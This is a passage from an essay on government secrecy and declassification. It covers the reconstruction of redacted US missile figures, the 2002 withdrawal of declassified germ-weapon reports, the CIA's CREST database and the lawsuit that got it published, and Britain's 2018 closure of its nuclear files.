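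The method requires an earlier version of the same text and can't reveal passages that both sets of reviewers deleted, such as those on page 12 of the McNamara memorandum. It also can't show why the reviewers changed their minds. They were probably following a rule rather than making occasional slips, because the two copies of that memorandum differ on at least 19 pages and the reviewers removed the same kind of information from all three documents.

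### Filling in the blanks by arithmetic

Burr could sometimes recover deleted numbers even without an earlier version of the document. In March 1967 Raymond Garthoff, a State Department expert on Soviet affairs, wrote a Top Secret memorandum comparing the two sides' forces. The Johnson Library released it in 2004, after a seven-year wait. Reviewers left in more of the Soviet figures, which came from secret intelligence, than of the American ones, which were public.

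From the defense secretaries' reports, Burr worked out that the deleted figures were 934 Minuteman missiles and 592 submarine missiles, give or take a few. With the 54 Titans, that makes 988 missiles on land and 1,580 in all. Both totals were also deleted from the memorandum, as was the number of submarines, which was 37. The full fleet of 41 submarines carried 656 missiles, or 16 each, so 37 submarines would carry 592.

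### The reviewers' reasons

Pentagon reviewers justified deleting the missile numbers under the executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act. They cited the order's category for "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", which is broad enough to cover almost any figure about a weapon. But the order also required identifiable damage, and it is hard to see what damage could come from releasing a number that Laird had given to Congress 35 years earlier.

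The Energy Department had made a more general argument in 1999, though not about missile counts. It warned that an adversary can combine small pieces of information, so one accurate figure reveals others. It also argued that official documents are more useful to a spy than rumors because they confirm what the spy has heard elsewhere.

Garthoff's memorandum shows that some figures can be used to work out others. But deleting one figure protects the rest only if the figures needed to work them out are also secret, and these had been published. Even the step from missiles to warheads was public, because in 1974 another defense secretary, James Schlesinger, published the total number of bombs and missile warheads on each side. The argument about confirmation also fails, because Laird's and Schlesinger's reports were official.

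On September 26, 2006, after an appeal, the Pentagon released Laird's charts in full. Burr described the release as a routine correction of a mistake. Appeals over other documents in his collection were still pending that October.

### Where the bombs were

The reviewers have a stronger case for secrecy about the countries that hosted American nuclear weapons. Outsiders had identified many of them, but an official admission could still embarrass an ally. The Energy Department warned that disclosure might violate international agreements, and governments such as Japan's and Turkey's resisted it.

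In October 1968 the State Department drafted a compendium of these arrangements in 23 sections. When the National Security Archive asked for it, the Pentagon deleted the names of the countries and nearly everything else. It cited war plans still in effect, diplomatic relations and the Atomic Energy Act.

Burr tried to identify the countries from what was left. The sections seemed to be in alphabetical order, and longer ones suggested a more complicated relationship. One section referred to a "consent agreement" of January 13, 1962. The United States and Italy had signed one that day, and its text was already public, so the section had to be about Italy. He could not identify other sections, and he found no pages that fitted West Germany or the Philippines, although both hosted weapons in 1968.

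The secrecy was also inconsistent. In 1999 the Pentagon acknowledged that Britain and West Germany had been deployment sites, but by 2006 it was withholding that information again. Canada had declassified its side of an arrangement that the United States still kept secret.

In 1958 British and American officials agreed on how nuclear forces based in Britain would go into action if war broke out. Before releasing the text, American reviewers removed the Formerly Restricted Data, including references to US weapons for the Royal Air Force. The historians Stephen Twigge and Len Scott reconstructed the whole agreement from British files and published it in 2000.

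By then the Eisenhower Library had released a full copy, in late 1999, but the two historians did not know. Years later, the National Security Archive reported that the CIA, replying to a 1994 request, had withheld in full what appears to be another copy. The archive could not see the document, but its date, signatory and file all matched. The CIA cited an exemption that protects information about its own organization and staff, which the agreement does not mention.

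### What has changed since 2006

The government has become more open about the total size of the nuclear stockpile. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, released more of the totals, and by April 2015 the published series ran from 1962 to 2014. FAS's *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* lists the series, along with an October 2016 briefing by a working group on declassifying Formerly Restricted Data.

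Locations have stayed secret longer. According to the National Security Archive's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015), the deployments in Italy, Turkey, Belgium and the Netherlands were still officially secret that year.

The Kyl-Lott rules have changed little, but the public now learns less about their results. In 2008 Congress replaced the department's quarterly reports with one every two years, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In December 2025 it moved the law to another part of the Code, keeping the page-by-page check and the biennial report. FAS's list of the department's documents, last updated in December 2022, includes no biennial reports. The latest report listed is the twenty-fifth, from May 2007.

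## Declassified germ-weapon reports and the files closed after September 2001

Under the Atomic Energy Act, an old bomb design stays secret even if an agency declassifies the rest of the file. No similar law covers germ weapons. A report about them is secret only while officials keep it classified under the executive order. By January 2002, officials had declassified hundreds of these reports and were selling them to the public.

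The reports came from the biological weapons program that the United States ran from 1943 to 1969. They included laboratory studies, production methods and plant designs. The government renounced germ warfare in 1969 and dismantled its arsenal but kept the reports.

### Fifteen dollars a copy

On January 13, 2002, the New York Times published William Broad's *U.S. Selling Papers Showing How to Make Germ Weapons* on its front page. The sales Broad described were routine. The Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's main repository for technical reports, passed many declassified ones to a Commerce Department office, which sold them through its website. A 57-page report from 1952 cost $15. Buyers had to mail a freedom of information request for some of the more sensitive unclassified reports.

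Experts told Broad that after 1969 fewer scientists were available to judge what was safe to release, so officials relied increasingly on automatic declassification. The Clinton administration then pressed agencies to open whatever they could. Around 2000, Fort Detrick, the Maryland Army post that had housed the program, began looking for more reports to declassify. The reviewer, Harry Dangerfield, a physician who had worked there during the weapons years, had 3,500 documents to assess. He instead planned to recommend reclassifying more than 200 reports that he considered how-to manuals.

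Shortly before the attacks of September 2001, Raymond Zilinskas of the Monterey Institute and Seth Carus of the National Defense University had already proposed that a group of experts read the old literature and decide what to reclassify. The proposal began to look urgent that autumn, when letters containing anthrax killed five people.

By mid-February 2002 the Bush administration had withdrawn over 6,600 technical reports on the production of biological and chemical weapons, according to *Secrecy and Science* (2002), an issue of Steven Aftergood's Federation of American Scientists newsletter, Secrecy News. That is about 30 times the number Dangerfield had singled out, although his count did not include chemical weapons. Officials closed the reports before reviewing them. The Pentagon's technical center said that panels of scientists would decide which to reopen and which to reclassify.

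The public learned of the withdrawal from another article by Broad. The Congressional Research Service took the figure from the newspaper when it described the withdrawal to Congress that April in *Possible Impacts of Major Counter Terrorism Security Actions*.

### Closing a report without reclassifying it

President Clinton's 1995 order barred agencies from reclassifying information after its official release, and President Bush did not lift that ban until 2003. In the meantime, officials restricted access to the reports without reclassifying them.

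The easiest way to restrict the reports was to stop selling them. Aftergood had told Broad that agencies could do this and require a freedom of information request instead. A request takes longer than an online order, and the requester has to know which report to ask for.

Officials could also delay answering requests for the withdrawn reports. Steven Garfinkel, who had recently retired as director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), said that people could still ask for the reports but that delays would limit their distribution, according to a Reuters summary reposted as Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*. Garfinkel described delay as a deliberate control, whereas historians usually attribute slow replies to backlogs.

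Requests had also become easier to refuse. Under a 1993 policy, the Justice Department encouraged agencies to release even exempt documents unless they could foresee harm. In October 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft replaced this policy with a promise to defend any refusal that had a "sound legal basis". A House committee rejected the new standard (Knezo, 2003, *“Sensitive But Unclassified” and Other Federal Security Controls*), but agencies continued to work under it.

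The White House then turned to labels. On March 19, 2002, President Bush's chief of staff, Andrew Card, sent every agency a memorandum, *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002), with guidance from ISOO and the Justice Department attached. The guidance divided records into three groups:

- Agencies were to keep classified information about such weapons classified.
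- They were to classify or reclassify unclassified information that could help someone make or use such weapons, if no one had ever properly disclosed it to the public.
- For other sensitive information that might not meet the standards for classification, they were to consider every exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The guidance called this group "sensitive but unclassified".

A report that the government had already sold could not fall into the second group, which left only the third. An administration official told Aftergood that the memorandum was "a direct result" of Broad's January article. Aftergood noted in Secrecy News' *White House Issues Guidance on Safeguarding Info* (2002) that the guidance gave no detailed criteria for the third group. Agencies were to weigh the risks against the benefits of open science case by case.

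Some agencies already used the label freely. Knezo found that Navy guidance from the 1990s applied it to "all business conducted within the federal government", and that in 2002 the Interior Department applied it to all its unclassified computer systems.

In 1981, Congress authorized a stronger tool for nuclear information, a category called "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information". The category expressly includes weapon designs that the government has already declassified, and it is exempt from freedom of information requests, according to the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The Energy Department reads the Atomic Energy Act as forbidding it to reclassify weapons information that it has declassified. Its officials sometimes got around this by withholding the information under the 1981 category, Aftergood wrote in Secrecy News' *Do Declassified Bioweapon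 Documents Pose a Threat?* (2002).

In 2009 the Pentagon's technical center opened a password-protected website that gave authorized users access to unclassified but controlled reports, FAS (2009) reported.

### An audit of 28 policies

The National Security Archive, the private group that had helped expose the secret withdrawals at the National Archives, tried to find out what the labels meant in practice. It published the results in March 2006 as *Pseudo-Secrets* (National Security Archive, 2006).

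In January 2003 the group had sent 35 agencies a freedom of information request for records on the Card memorandum. The 24 agencies that supplied documents had all taken some action. At least ten had removed material from their websites or blocked access to it, and at least 16 had urged staff to make fuller use of the exemptions. The Energy Department listed key words for spotting nuclear information, including the names of people who had worked on weapons. Only the Environmental Protection Agency and the Defense Department also reminded staff of the benefits of disclosure. The group acknowledged that some of the new security measures were overdue.

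Replies took between 9 and 702 working days. The CIA and the Agency for International Development had given no substantive answer after more than three years.

In February 2005, the group sent a second round of requests to more than 40 agencies for their rules on sensitive unclassified information. A year later, only 20 had supplied documents, so the group filled some of the gaps from public sources. It identified 28 separate policies. Most agencies had written their own, which were not based on a statute or regulation.

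Only one of the 28 policies let a restriction lapse automatically after a set time or event. Twelve did not make clear who could remove a marking, or how. Classification, by contrast, normally expires within 25 years. A weapons report could therefore lose its classification and then receive a marking with no end date.

Eight policies let any employee apply a marking, including the one at the Department of Homeland Security, which had more than 180,000 employees. Only seven policies warned against using markings for improper purposes, such as hiding embarrassing or illegal conduct, which the classification order expressly forbids. The public had no procedure for challenging a marking.

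The group audited agencies' rules for the markings, but it could not tell how many documents carried one or how often a marking led to a refusal, because agencies generally did not monitor their use. The Justice Department acknowledged in its 2004 guide to the Freedom of Information Act that such labels might cover information that no exemption protects. But some agencies required a senior official to review each marked document before its release, which could delay even a request that was bound to succeed. Beginning in 2010, the Controlled Unclassified Information program replaced these policies.

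### "Records of concern"

The National Archives began its own program in November 2001 to keep terrorists from finding useful material in its reading rooms. The program involved no secret agreements like those the Archives made with the CIA and the Air Force, and its staff told the public that the program existed.

The National Archives' *Interim Guidance 1600-3* (2002) defined a record as "of concern" if it gave "relatively current, accurate, and detailed information" about a place or system crucial to defense, infrastructure, national monuments or personal identity. Staff had to check such records before anyone could read them, even if the records had been open before. They labeled unchecked boxes "To Be Screened" and told readers why they had to wait. Readers had to put their full name and identification number on every request slip. While the Archives consulted other agencies about a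 doubtful record, staff were to keep it available unless it clearly fell under one of the listed restrictions.

The National Archives' public notice, *Access to Archival Materials in the Context of Concern about Terrorism*, added that withdrawing a file might be necessary "in rare cases" but gave no figures. Outsiders could therefore learn of the restriction and its legal authority, but not its extent.

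For *AP: 1M archived pages removed post-9/11* (2007), Associated Press reporters Frank Bass and Randy Herschaft used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the program's monthly progress reports. Though partly blacked out, the reports showed that archivists had removed about 1.1 million pages. Matthew Aid had needed his own photocopies to prove that documents were missing, but Bass and Herschaft could do without copies because they requested the paperwork that the removals had generated. The Archives' public log of withdrawals could not have helped them, since it covers only withdrawals made for classification reasons.

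Staff removed some boxes without significant review. Steve Tilley, who ran the program, said they felt they couldn't take the time and did not always have the expertise. They withdrew about 200,000 pages of naval building plans on microfilm, almost a fifth of the total, because they had no time to examine each document.

Archivists removed only about one in 570 of the as many as 625 million pages they had identified as ones the program might affect. But many of the removed records did not fit the Archives' own definition. Papers from a collection on the Lower Colorado River Authority were 114 years old, so they were not "relatively current". Staff also withdrew a 1960 map of a reservoir in Tennessee and the 1967 architectural drawings for Lyndon Johnson's presidential library. Removing a 1960 report on tribal enrollment in Alaska, however, served the program's aim of preventing identity theft,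 because the report contained Social Security numbers.

Some removals were easier to defend. They included nearly half of a large federal database on government facilities, and records of an office in the Surgeon General's department that studied biological weapons in the 1940s.

The archivists showed little sign of wanting to hide more than they had to. Their internal emails and memos show that they tried to limit the removals, and one senior official was pleased to report that all was quiet. Tom Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said that experts who knew of the program generally thought the officials had done an acceptable job, though he thought the government was hiding weaknesses it should have fixed. Patrice McDermott of OpenTheGovernment.org wanted a public register of the withdrawn documents. Without one, a reader could discover a closure only by asking for the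 file.

### Sixteen cartons from Fort Detrick

A researcher studying the history of the germ-weapons program asked the National Archives for Fort Detrick's files from 1946 to 1956. Staff brought her 16 cartons, in which a withdrawal notice had replaced each file. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, told FAS about the incident (2006).

The account is secondhand and does not name the researcher. But the Seattle Times' *From dart guns to germ aerosols, U.S. Army researched biowarfare* (2004) had already reported that the Archives had closed these records. It called them "reclassified", probably loosely, since no agency had reported a reclassification to ISOO by then and the Archives had other grounds for withholding papers on weapons. Leitenberg said that the notices were dated after 2002. A notice can be dated years after the decision to withdraw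 a record, so the dates do not show which program was responsible.

Ten years of files from a military post probably contained more than weapons instructions, so closing all of them also shut off evidence about what the government had done. When the Baltimore Sun investigated Fort Detrick's Special Operations Division, which had supplied poisons to the CIA, the Army said it could find no records of the division. The National Archives had no mention of it either. Decades earlier, a CIA investigator had written that those involved routinely kept few or no records. Outsiders could not tell whether a given paper had never existed, was lost or was in closed storage.

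### Can the government take instructions back?

Automatic declassification is based on the assumption that secrets become less dangerous with age. This is true of most war plans and diplomatic quarrels, but a weapons production method that worked in 1952 may still work. Card told agencies to protect weapons information "regardless of its age", and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham repeated this to staff in a Department of Energy (2002) memorandum.

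This argument is stronger for germ weapons than for nuclear ones. Anyone with a leaked design for a nuclear bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to get. The National Academies pointed out that biological weapons do not necessarily require such rare materials or dedicated facilities. Instructions may therefore be a larger part of what an attacker lacks.

Aftergood replied to Broad's article two days after it appeared. He objected to experts calling the reports a "cookbook", because making a biological weapon takes practical skill that a technical report cannot easily convey. Much of the technology also has medical and industrial uses, so reclassifying it might achieve nothing. The microbiologist George Smith told Aftergood that no one could judge the danger from the reports' titles, however alarming they sounded. Some officials knew little more than the titles.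 The White House science adviser, John Marburger, said he had not personally seen the documents, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Bush might limit distribution of germ weapons information* (2002).

The point about practical skill shows that the reports are not enough by themselves, but they may still help an attacker. In the same newsletter Aftergood quoted Gerald Epstein, a Defense Department analyst, who thought that a patient and sophisticated enemy would probably succeed whatever the controls. But Epstein added that not every would-be attacker is sophisticated, patient or rich, and that making the work harder for the others has value. Aftergood later moved partway toward this view. In *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (Aftergood, 2006), he called the 2002 withdrawal "probably prudent", though he still complained that it had set off a continuing expansion of controls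 on unclassified information.

The case for closing a few hundred weapons manuals after experts have read them seems strong, but it gives little support to closing reservoir maps, or whole cartons that no one has had time to read. The National Academies concluded that mandatory controls on information from life-sciences research would be difficult and expensive "with little likely gain in genuine security". But that finding concerned current research, which scientists need far more than they need old weapons manuals.

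Zilinskas wanted the reports closed, though he had obtained at least one from the government himself. He conceded that the government could not recover the copies it had already sold and could only stop releasing more. Experts told Broad that reclassification might work fairly well for reports that had been declassified but not yet distributed, as was the case for some at Fort Detrick. Garfinkel warned that reclassifying reports already in circulation could draw attention to information that few people would otherwise have noticed. In its 2006 audit, ISOO reached a similar conclusion about records already published elsewhere.

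In October 2001 the government asked federal depository libraries, reportedly 335 of them, to withdraw and destroy a CD-ROM about large public water supplies. It could do this because material in those libraries remains government property and it knew where the discs were. A report sold to a private customer no longer belonged to the government, which also didn't know where it was. A report that had been on sale for years would also be unlikely to qualify for reclassification under today's executive order, which allows it only if the government can reasonably recover the information.

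Documents published online are even harder to recover. In November 2006, after another article by Broad, the government shut down a public website of captured Iraqi documents because some nuclear experts said they contained sensitive weapons information. Officials had reviewed and cleared the documents before posting them, and visitors could have saved copies before the site closed.

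## The CIA's declassified database that could be read at four computers

The CIA guarded its own declassified files more closely than the government had guarded the captured Iraqi documents. From 2000 it kept millions of pages in a digital database called the CIA Records Search Tool (CREST). The public could use CREST only at four computers in the National Archives building at College Park, Maryland, where visitors could search and print documents but not save them.

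The CIA had declassified every page in CREST and considered it released, but inconvenience kept most people from reading it. According to the CIA (2017), the database held about 930,000 documents and more than 12 million pages by January 2017. They included intelligence reports from the 1940s to the 1990s, translations of foreign technical articles, and the files of STAR GATE, a program that tried to use psychics as spies. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, noted that Tim Weiner's history of the CIA, *Legacy of Ashes*, drew on CREST.

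### What each control prevented

The simplest control on access was the location. On its website, the CIA conceded that a trip to College Park might be "an obstacle to many researchers". A spokesman later said that presidential libraries also had CREST systems, but the website sent researchers to College Park. The terminals were also hard to discover. Emma Best, a transparency activist then known as Michael Best, complained that the Archives listed them on its page for online databases although they weren't online, according to the International Business Times' *CIA database where declassified files are held*.

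Jeffrey Scudder, a former CIA officer, told Courthouse News that the room was closed on weekends (*CIA Sued for Papering Over Digital Records*). Anyone with a weekday job therefore had to take time off to use it, even if they lived nearby.

The ban on electronic copying probably mattered most. By 2013, visitors had printed about 1.1 million pages from a collection of more than 11 million. Even if no page was printed twice, nine-tenths of the collection had never left the room on paper. Printouts also couldn't be searched electronically, so a historian with a thousand pages had to read through them or scan them again. The ban also prevented anyone from posting the whole collection for others to check.

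The search index made the database usable but had gaps. It relied on software that converted images of pages into text, and the CIA (2008) warned in its user's manual that a search would miss any words the software had misread. Title searches worked properly only if the user put asterisks around the search term. A search that found nothing therefore didn't prove that CREST lacked a document.

In 2009 the CIA put a partial index online. It gave each document's title, date, length and original classification, and whether the CIA had released it in full or in part, but not the text. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists searched it for the federation's name. He found two documents from 1972, one of them eight pages long and partly censored, but he couldn't tell exactly what either was without going to College Park or filing a freedom of information request. An official at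 another agency told him the index would just "drive their FOIA numbers up".

The index did give outsiders one way to look for missing records. In an earlier manual, the CIA (2003) explained that each document's number encoded its original box, folder and position in the folder. A gap in the sequence could mean that the CIA had held a document back, and the sample folder pictured in the manual has several gaps. But a gap could also appear because the CIA sent some released records to the National Archives on paper instead of adding them to CREST.

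The last control was surveillance. Cameras filmed users, and a notice at the terminals said that the system logged their search terms, the files they viewed and printed, and the length of their session, but not their names. According to the notice, the log helped the CIA improve the system and detect tampering.

Michael Morisy, the founder of MuckRock, a website that files and publishes freedom of information requests, asked the CIA for ten minutes of video showing his lawyer, Kel McClanahan, at a terminal, and enclosed McClanahan's consent (Morisy, 2013, *Select CREST Footage*). The CIA rejected the request as too vague, burdensome or otherwise impossible to process. Morisy then requested the log for the same ten minutes (Morisy, 2014, *CREST Anonymous Data Collection*) and records on how the CIA used such logs (Morisy, 2014, *CREST Anonymous Data Usage*). The CIA acknowledged both requests,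 but the published correspondence doesn't show that it released any records.

According to Morisy, the CIA cited this monitoring as a reason not to hand over the whole database. Visitors were allowed to print pages, so monitoring could not stop them from taking any particular page home. At most, it could show the CIA that someone was systematically collecting pages on one subject.

### The mosaic argument

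The CIA said it was protecting intelligence sources and methods by refusing to release an electronic copy, but its reviewers had already checked each page for those secrets. Aftergood inferred that the agency thought a clever analyst could extract further secrets from the collection as a whole. This is the mosaic argument, that items harmless on their own can reveal a secret when combined.

Suppose one released page shows that a CIA officer flew to Vienna in May 1958. A second page describes a meeting there that month with a source whose name is blacked out. A third, from a collection of translations, mentions a Soviet engineer who attended a conference in Vienna the same week. Each page is harmless by itself, but together they suggest who the source was.

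The argument has some basis in law and in experience. Under Obama's executive order, an agency may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item does, and that connection meets the standard for classification. William Burr showed that such reconstruction is possible when he recovered deleted missile counts from published figures. A complete electronic copy would make it easier, because a computer could match names and dates across all 12 million pages or compare differently censored copies of the same report, which nobody could do by hand at a terminal.

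However, the argument is a weak reason for withholding the whole database. The terminals at College Park already let users search the full text, including for two words that appeared close together, so a spy who knew what connection to look for could have found it there.

The controls also hindered historians and journalists more than foreign spies, who had options the others lacked. Someone able to piece together a secret from millions of pages is likely to work for a foreign intelligence service, which could afford to send people to College Park for years. In a statement for MuckRock's lawsuit, Scudder said that an intruder could take the cover off a terminal, plug in a hard drive and leave with the data before anyone noticed.

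Aftergood called the danger "undemonstrated", and the CIA's later conduct supports him. In early 2015, while still refusing to give anyone a copy of the database, the agency said it intended to put the whole collection online within four years. Publication would expose any hidden mosaic to everyone. The CIA may have decided that the old connections no longer mattered, or checked for dangerous combinations before publishing. Either would have justified withholding particular groups of documents for a time, but not confining the entire collection to one room for 16 years.

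### Shrinking estimates

Cost may explain the arrangement in 2000, when putting millions of page images on a website would have been expensive, but the restriction became harder to defend as storage got cheaper. In 2009 Aftergood also argued, on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, that it conflicted with the executive order then in force, which called for the "effective utilization" of databases of declassified records.

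On July 1, 2011, Smathers requested the entire database in electronic form and offered to supply a USB drive (*CREST database (CIA)*, 2011). According to McClanahan, in *Our three-year saga to release 13 million pages of CIA secrets*, the CIA refused under the exemption for classified information, although every record was declassified. Morisy made essentially the same request on June 4, 2014 (*CREST Records*, 2014). MuckRock sued the CIA over other requests six days later and added the CREST request to the case on July 8, according to *MuckRock, LLC v. Central Intelligence Agency* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018).

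In court the CIA relied on the amount of work involved. Its estimates fell quickly.

| Date | Estimate | Task |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 28 years | Clean the files one by one and copy them to 1,200 discs for MuckRock |
| February 2015 | 6 years | Prepare a copy for MuckRock from existing backup discs |
| February 2015 | 4 years | Put the database online |
| November 2016 | Within a year | Put the database online |

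The first estimate assumed that staff would have to edit each file by hand to remove metadata, hidden information that a computer can attach to a file. The CIA said that just opening a file might add some. But in the same declaration, it said it used this image format because the files were "very hard to alter or to supplement with additional data".

A month later the CIA told the court that the staff who ran CREST had a stack of backup discs in a corner. It cut its estimate to six years and asked for $108,000 in advance if it had to process the request. It argued that there was no public interest in the copy because people could already print the pages at College Park.

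Scudder replied that June that the whole database would fit on a one-terabyte hard drive costing $70 and that widely available programs could remove metadata automatically. His size estimate is plausible, since 1,200 CDs at about 700 megabytes each hold about 840 gigabytes. Scudder had a grievance against the CIA, which he had left under pressure after requesting articles from its internal journal. But he had worked in its information technology office, and the discs in the corner had already shown that the first estimate was wrong.

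Most of these details come from McClanahan, who opposed the CIA in the case. The Office of Government Information Services (2015), the federal ombudsman for freedom of information, confirmed part of the account in a letter to the National Security Archive. The Archive, a private group, had requested the database in February 2015, and the CIA had refused because of the burden and declined to process an appeal. The CIA also told the ombudsman that it would publish the database within four years. The ombudsman could not compel a release and closed the matter.

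The estimates are not directly comparable, since some covered a copy for one requester and others covered publication. But it is hard to see why giving the files to MuckRock should take longer than giving them to everyone. The CIA had never concealed the restriction. The lawsuit exposed how weak the reasons for it were, because the agency had to put them in sworn statements that McClanahan could compare with one another.

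### Printing the database to put it online

Printing was the only form of copying the CIA allowed, so in 2016 Best decided to print the documents at College Park, scan the printouts and post them on the Internet Archive, a free digital library. Best told the technology site Motherboard that scanning would take two to three years at 15,000 pages a day. At that rate, the collection's 11 million pages would take about 730 days of scanning.

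Best was therefore offering to print and rescan the collection in about a tenth of the time the CIA had first said it needed to copy its own files. The estimate assumed that the scanner would run full time and that Archives staff would keep the printers supplied with paper and ink. Best asked for $10,000 to buy equipment and raised more than $15,000, according to ClearanceJobs (2016).

In October 2016 a CIA spokesman told the Federation of American Scientists that the agency would move all of CREST to its website, but he gave no date. Best then halted the project, according to MuckRock's *How we sued the CIA and (mostly) won*. On November 18 the CIA promised the court that it would finish within a year, now citing "the high public interest" in the database. It posted the collection on January 17, 2017. A sign on one of the terminals announced that the CIA would retire it nine days later.

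The CIA announced the move as a sign of its commitment to openness and did not mention the lawsuit. Sunlight Foundation's *After MuckRock FOIA lawsuit, CIA publishes declassified documents online* (2017) gave MuckRock part of the credit. The CIA first disclosed its four-year plan to the court during the case and sped it up after Best's campaign, so outside pressure probably at least hastened publication. But MuckRock agreed that publication had made its claim moot, and the court dismissed the claim in February 2018 without deciding whether the CIA could lawfully have kept refusing.

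### Availability since 2017

The CIA's *Freedom of Information Act Electronic Reading Room*, which houses the collection, was still online on November 20, 2026. It is not publicly known whether every document posted in 2017 is still there. Counting the documents would not settle the question, because the CIA regularly adds new ones, which could mask removals. The CIA could also delete a page from the website without leaving anything like the withdrawal notices that Matthew Aid found in his folders.

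An outsider would need an independent list from 2017 to compare with the present collection, and at least a partial one exists. MuckRock's *FOIA FAQ*, a guide to the online collection published that September, used metadata compiled by Data.World, a data-sharing company, to identify about 90 searchable document types beyond the three listed in the CIA's own search guide. The metadata could also help reveal later removals, but it could not restore the missing text.

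On February 4, 2026, the CIA removed another long-standing publication, the World Factbook, from its website without warning or explanation (Kaur, 2026, *CIA terminates its World Factbook, overthrowing reference regime*). The Factbook, a reference work on the countries of the world, had been online since 1997. The programmer Simon Willison soon made a copy available, but its most recent material was from 2020.

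## The British nuclear files withdrawn in 2018

When staff at Britain's National Archives close a record, its entry normally stays in the public catalogue, whereas the CIA can delete a page from its website without leaving a notice. In December 2018, researchers found that the catalogue entries for previously open files on Britain's nuclear weapons and atomic energy programs read "closed whilst access is under review". Officials had declassified the records of the 1950s weapons tests decades earlier, according to The Conversation's *Cold War exhibition tries to airbrush Britain's dark history of nuclear testing*.

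Jon Agar, a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, said the files disappeared just before Christmas without explanation (The Sunday Post's *Nothing to see here as Scots nuclear files are put under wraps*). A message told readers to file a freedom of information request instead. The missing papers included accident reports and safety reviews from Dounreay, once Britain's center for fast reactor research.

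The withdrawal covered two groups of records. The ES files come from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, and the AB files cover atomic energy more broadly. The National Archives' *Records of the AB and ES series placed Access Under Review* later disclosed that the Ministry of Defence had asked the archives to close the ES files in July 2018 and the AB files in November. The first request came about five months before researchers noticed anything.

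Answering a question in Parliament, the minister Richard Harrington described the closure as a joint security review by the ministry, the Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which is responsible for old nuclear sites. He could not say how long the review would take, according to CND's *Deidre Brock MP raises questions on Britain's nuclear weapons archive files*. The authority told The Sunday Post that it expected to restore access to the "vast majority" of the files.

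Neither statement revealed what the reviewers were looking for. Agar suggested that officials had lost confidence in their earlier vetting, or that someone had found one item that should not have been public and officials feared there were more. Andrew Murrison, then a defense minister, later cited "emerging national security considerations" (*Nuclear Test Veterans*, 2024), an explanation that fits either guess.

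Outsiders knew about the restriction within weeks but underestimated its extent. Sue Rabbitt Roff, who studies the British tests, put the number of withdrawn files at about 1,700 (Roff, in *Why are files on British nuclear weapons development in Australia being removed*). The ministry later gave a total more than 40 times higher.

### Recall, retention and refusal

Under section 4(6) of the *Public Records Act 1958*, the National Archives must temporarily return a record if the department that transferred it asks for it. The subsection sets no deadline for the department to send the record back. The department does not have to give a reason for asking, as the National Archives' *Access status of ES/DEFE files* confirmed in reply to a request about 12 files on radiation safety at British nuclear tests in Australia.

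The ministry had recalled those 12 files between December 2024 and May 2025. When Kew receives such a recall, its public terminals show the record as "in use", so a visitor would probably assume that another reader had it. Seven of the files had nothing to do with the nuclear review, and the ministry gave Kew no reason for recalling them. The reason may have been harmless, since in January 2025 the ministry's Air Historical Branch began searching old files for the medical policy on nuclear tests, and it had to order some from Kew or read them there. The other five were ES files, which had apparently come back from the review, since Kew gave January 2025 as the date when they became unavailable. If so, the ministry can recall a file again after counting it as released.

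The biographer Andrew Lownie received a similar message about files on the protection of the royal family. He had cited them in an appeal for access to a closed file, arguing that they had been open for years without harm, and the judge asked to see them. Lownie ordered them for a visit in June 2022, but the day before, Kew told him that another reader had them. When he asked how that was possible, he learned that they were under review "due to an active legal case", he recounts in *The reclosure of files on the royal family*. In early 2024 the judge ordered the release of most of the closed file, but the files Lownie had cited remained closed.

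Under section 3(4) of the 1958 act, a department can also retain a record more than 20 years old instead of transferring it to Kew. The Secretary of State must approve this, and the approval usually lasts up to ten years and is renewable, according to the National Archives' *Public records system*. Readers lose no access they previously had, but the catalogue may still list the file.

Harrington had told Parliament that people could ask for the withdrawn files under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 14(1) of the act lets an authority refuse "vexatious" requests, which include reasonable ones that would take too much work. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (January 2021) announced that officials would apply this test to every request for a file under review, because they had received an unprecedented number of requests.

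The ministry had already used this ground at least once. In *Ministry of Defence* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, upheld the ministry's refusal to release several nuclear files. It also found that the ministry had taken too long to say which of them it held. The ministry had not yet collected some of them from Kew, so readers had lost access before the reviewers were ready to read them.

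The reasoning was circular, because the ministry had caused the flood of requests by closing the files and then cited it as grounds for refusing them. It did have a practical point, since answering requests one by one would have left specialists less time for the review. But the policy weakened the one remedy that Harrington had offered. In June 2020 the Ministry of Defence (2020) also told a requester that it had no plans to publish a schedule of the files it had reviewed or would review next, so readers could not follow the work file by file.

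### Five stages

The reviewers started with the files that were quickest to clear. Stage 1 covered two series unlikely to contain anything sensitive. In stage 2 the reviewers sorted selected records by original classification, and in stage 3 by date of creation. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted both stages. In stage 4 they checked titles in detail. In stage 5, specialists are examining the remaining 9,000 or so files in depth.

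The ministry reported its progress in July 2021 (*Review of nuclear archive records update*), November 2021 (*Review of nuclear archive records*), 2024 (*Review of nuclear archive records update*) and 2025 (*Review of nuclear archive records*). The figure for May 2024 comes from Murrison's statement.

| Date | Progress | Total released |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Stages 1 to 3 complete | about 38,000 |
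| November 2021 | Stage 4 complete, with about 29,000 more files released | about 67,000 |
| January 2024 | Over 1,300 files released in stage 5 | around 66,000 |
| May 2024 | Stage 5 continuing | about 68,000 |
| October 2025 | Over 5,200 files released in stage 5 | over 70,000 |

The ministry's web page still describes the review as ongoing. The latest figures appear to be those from October 2025, when fewer than 4,000 files remained closed.

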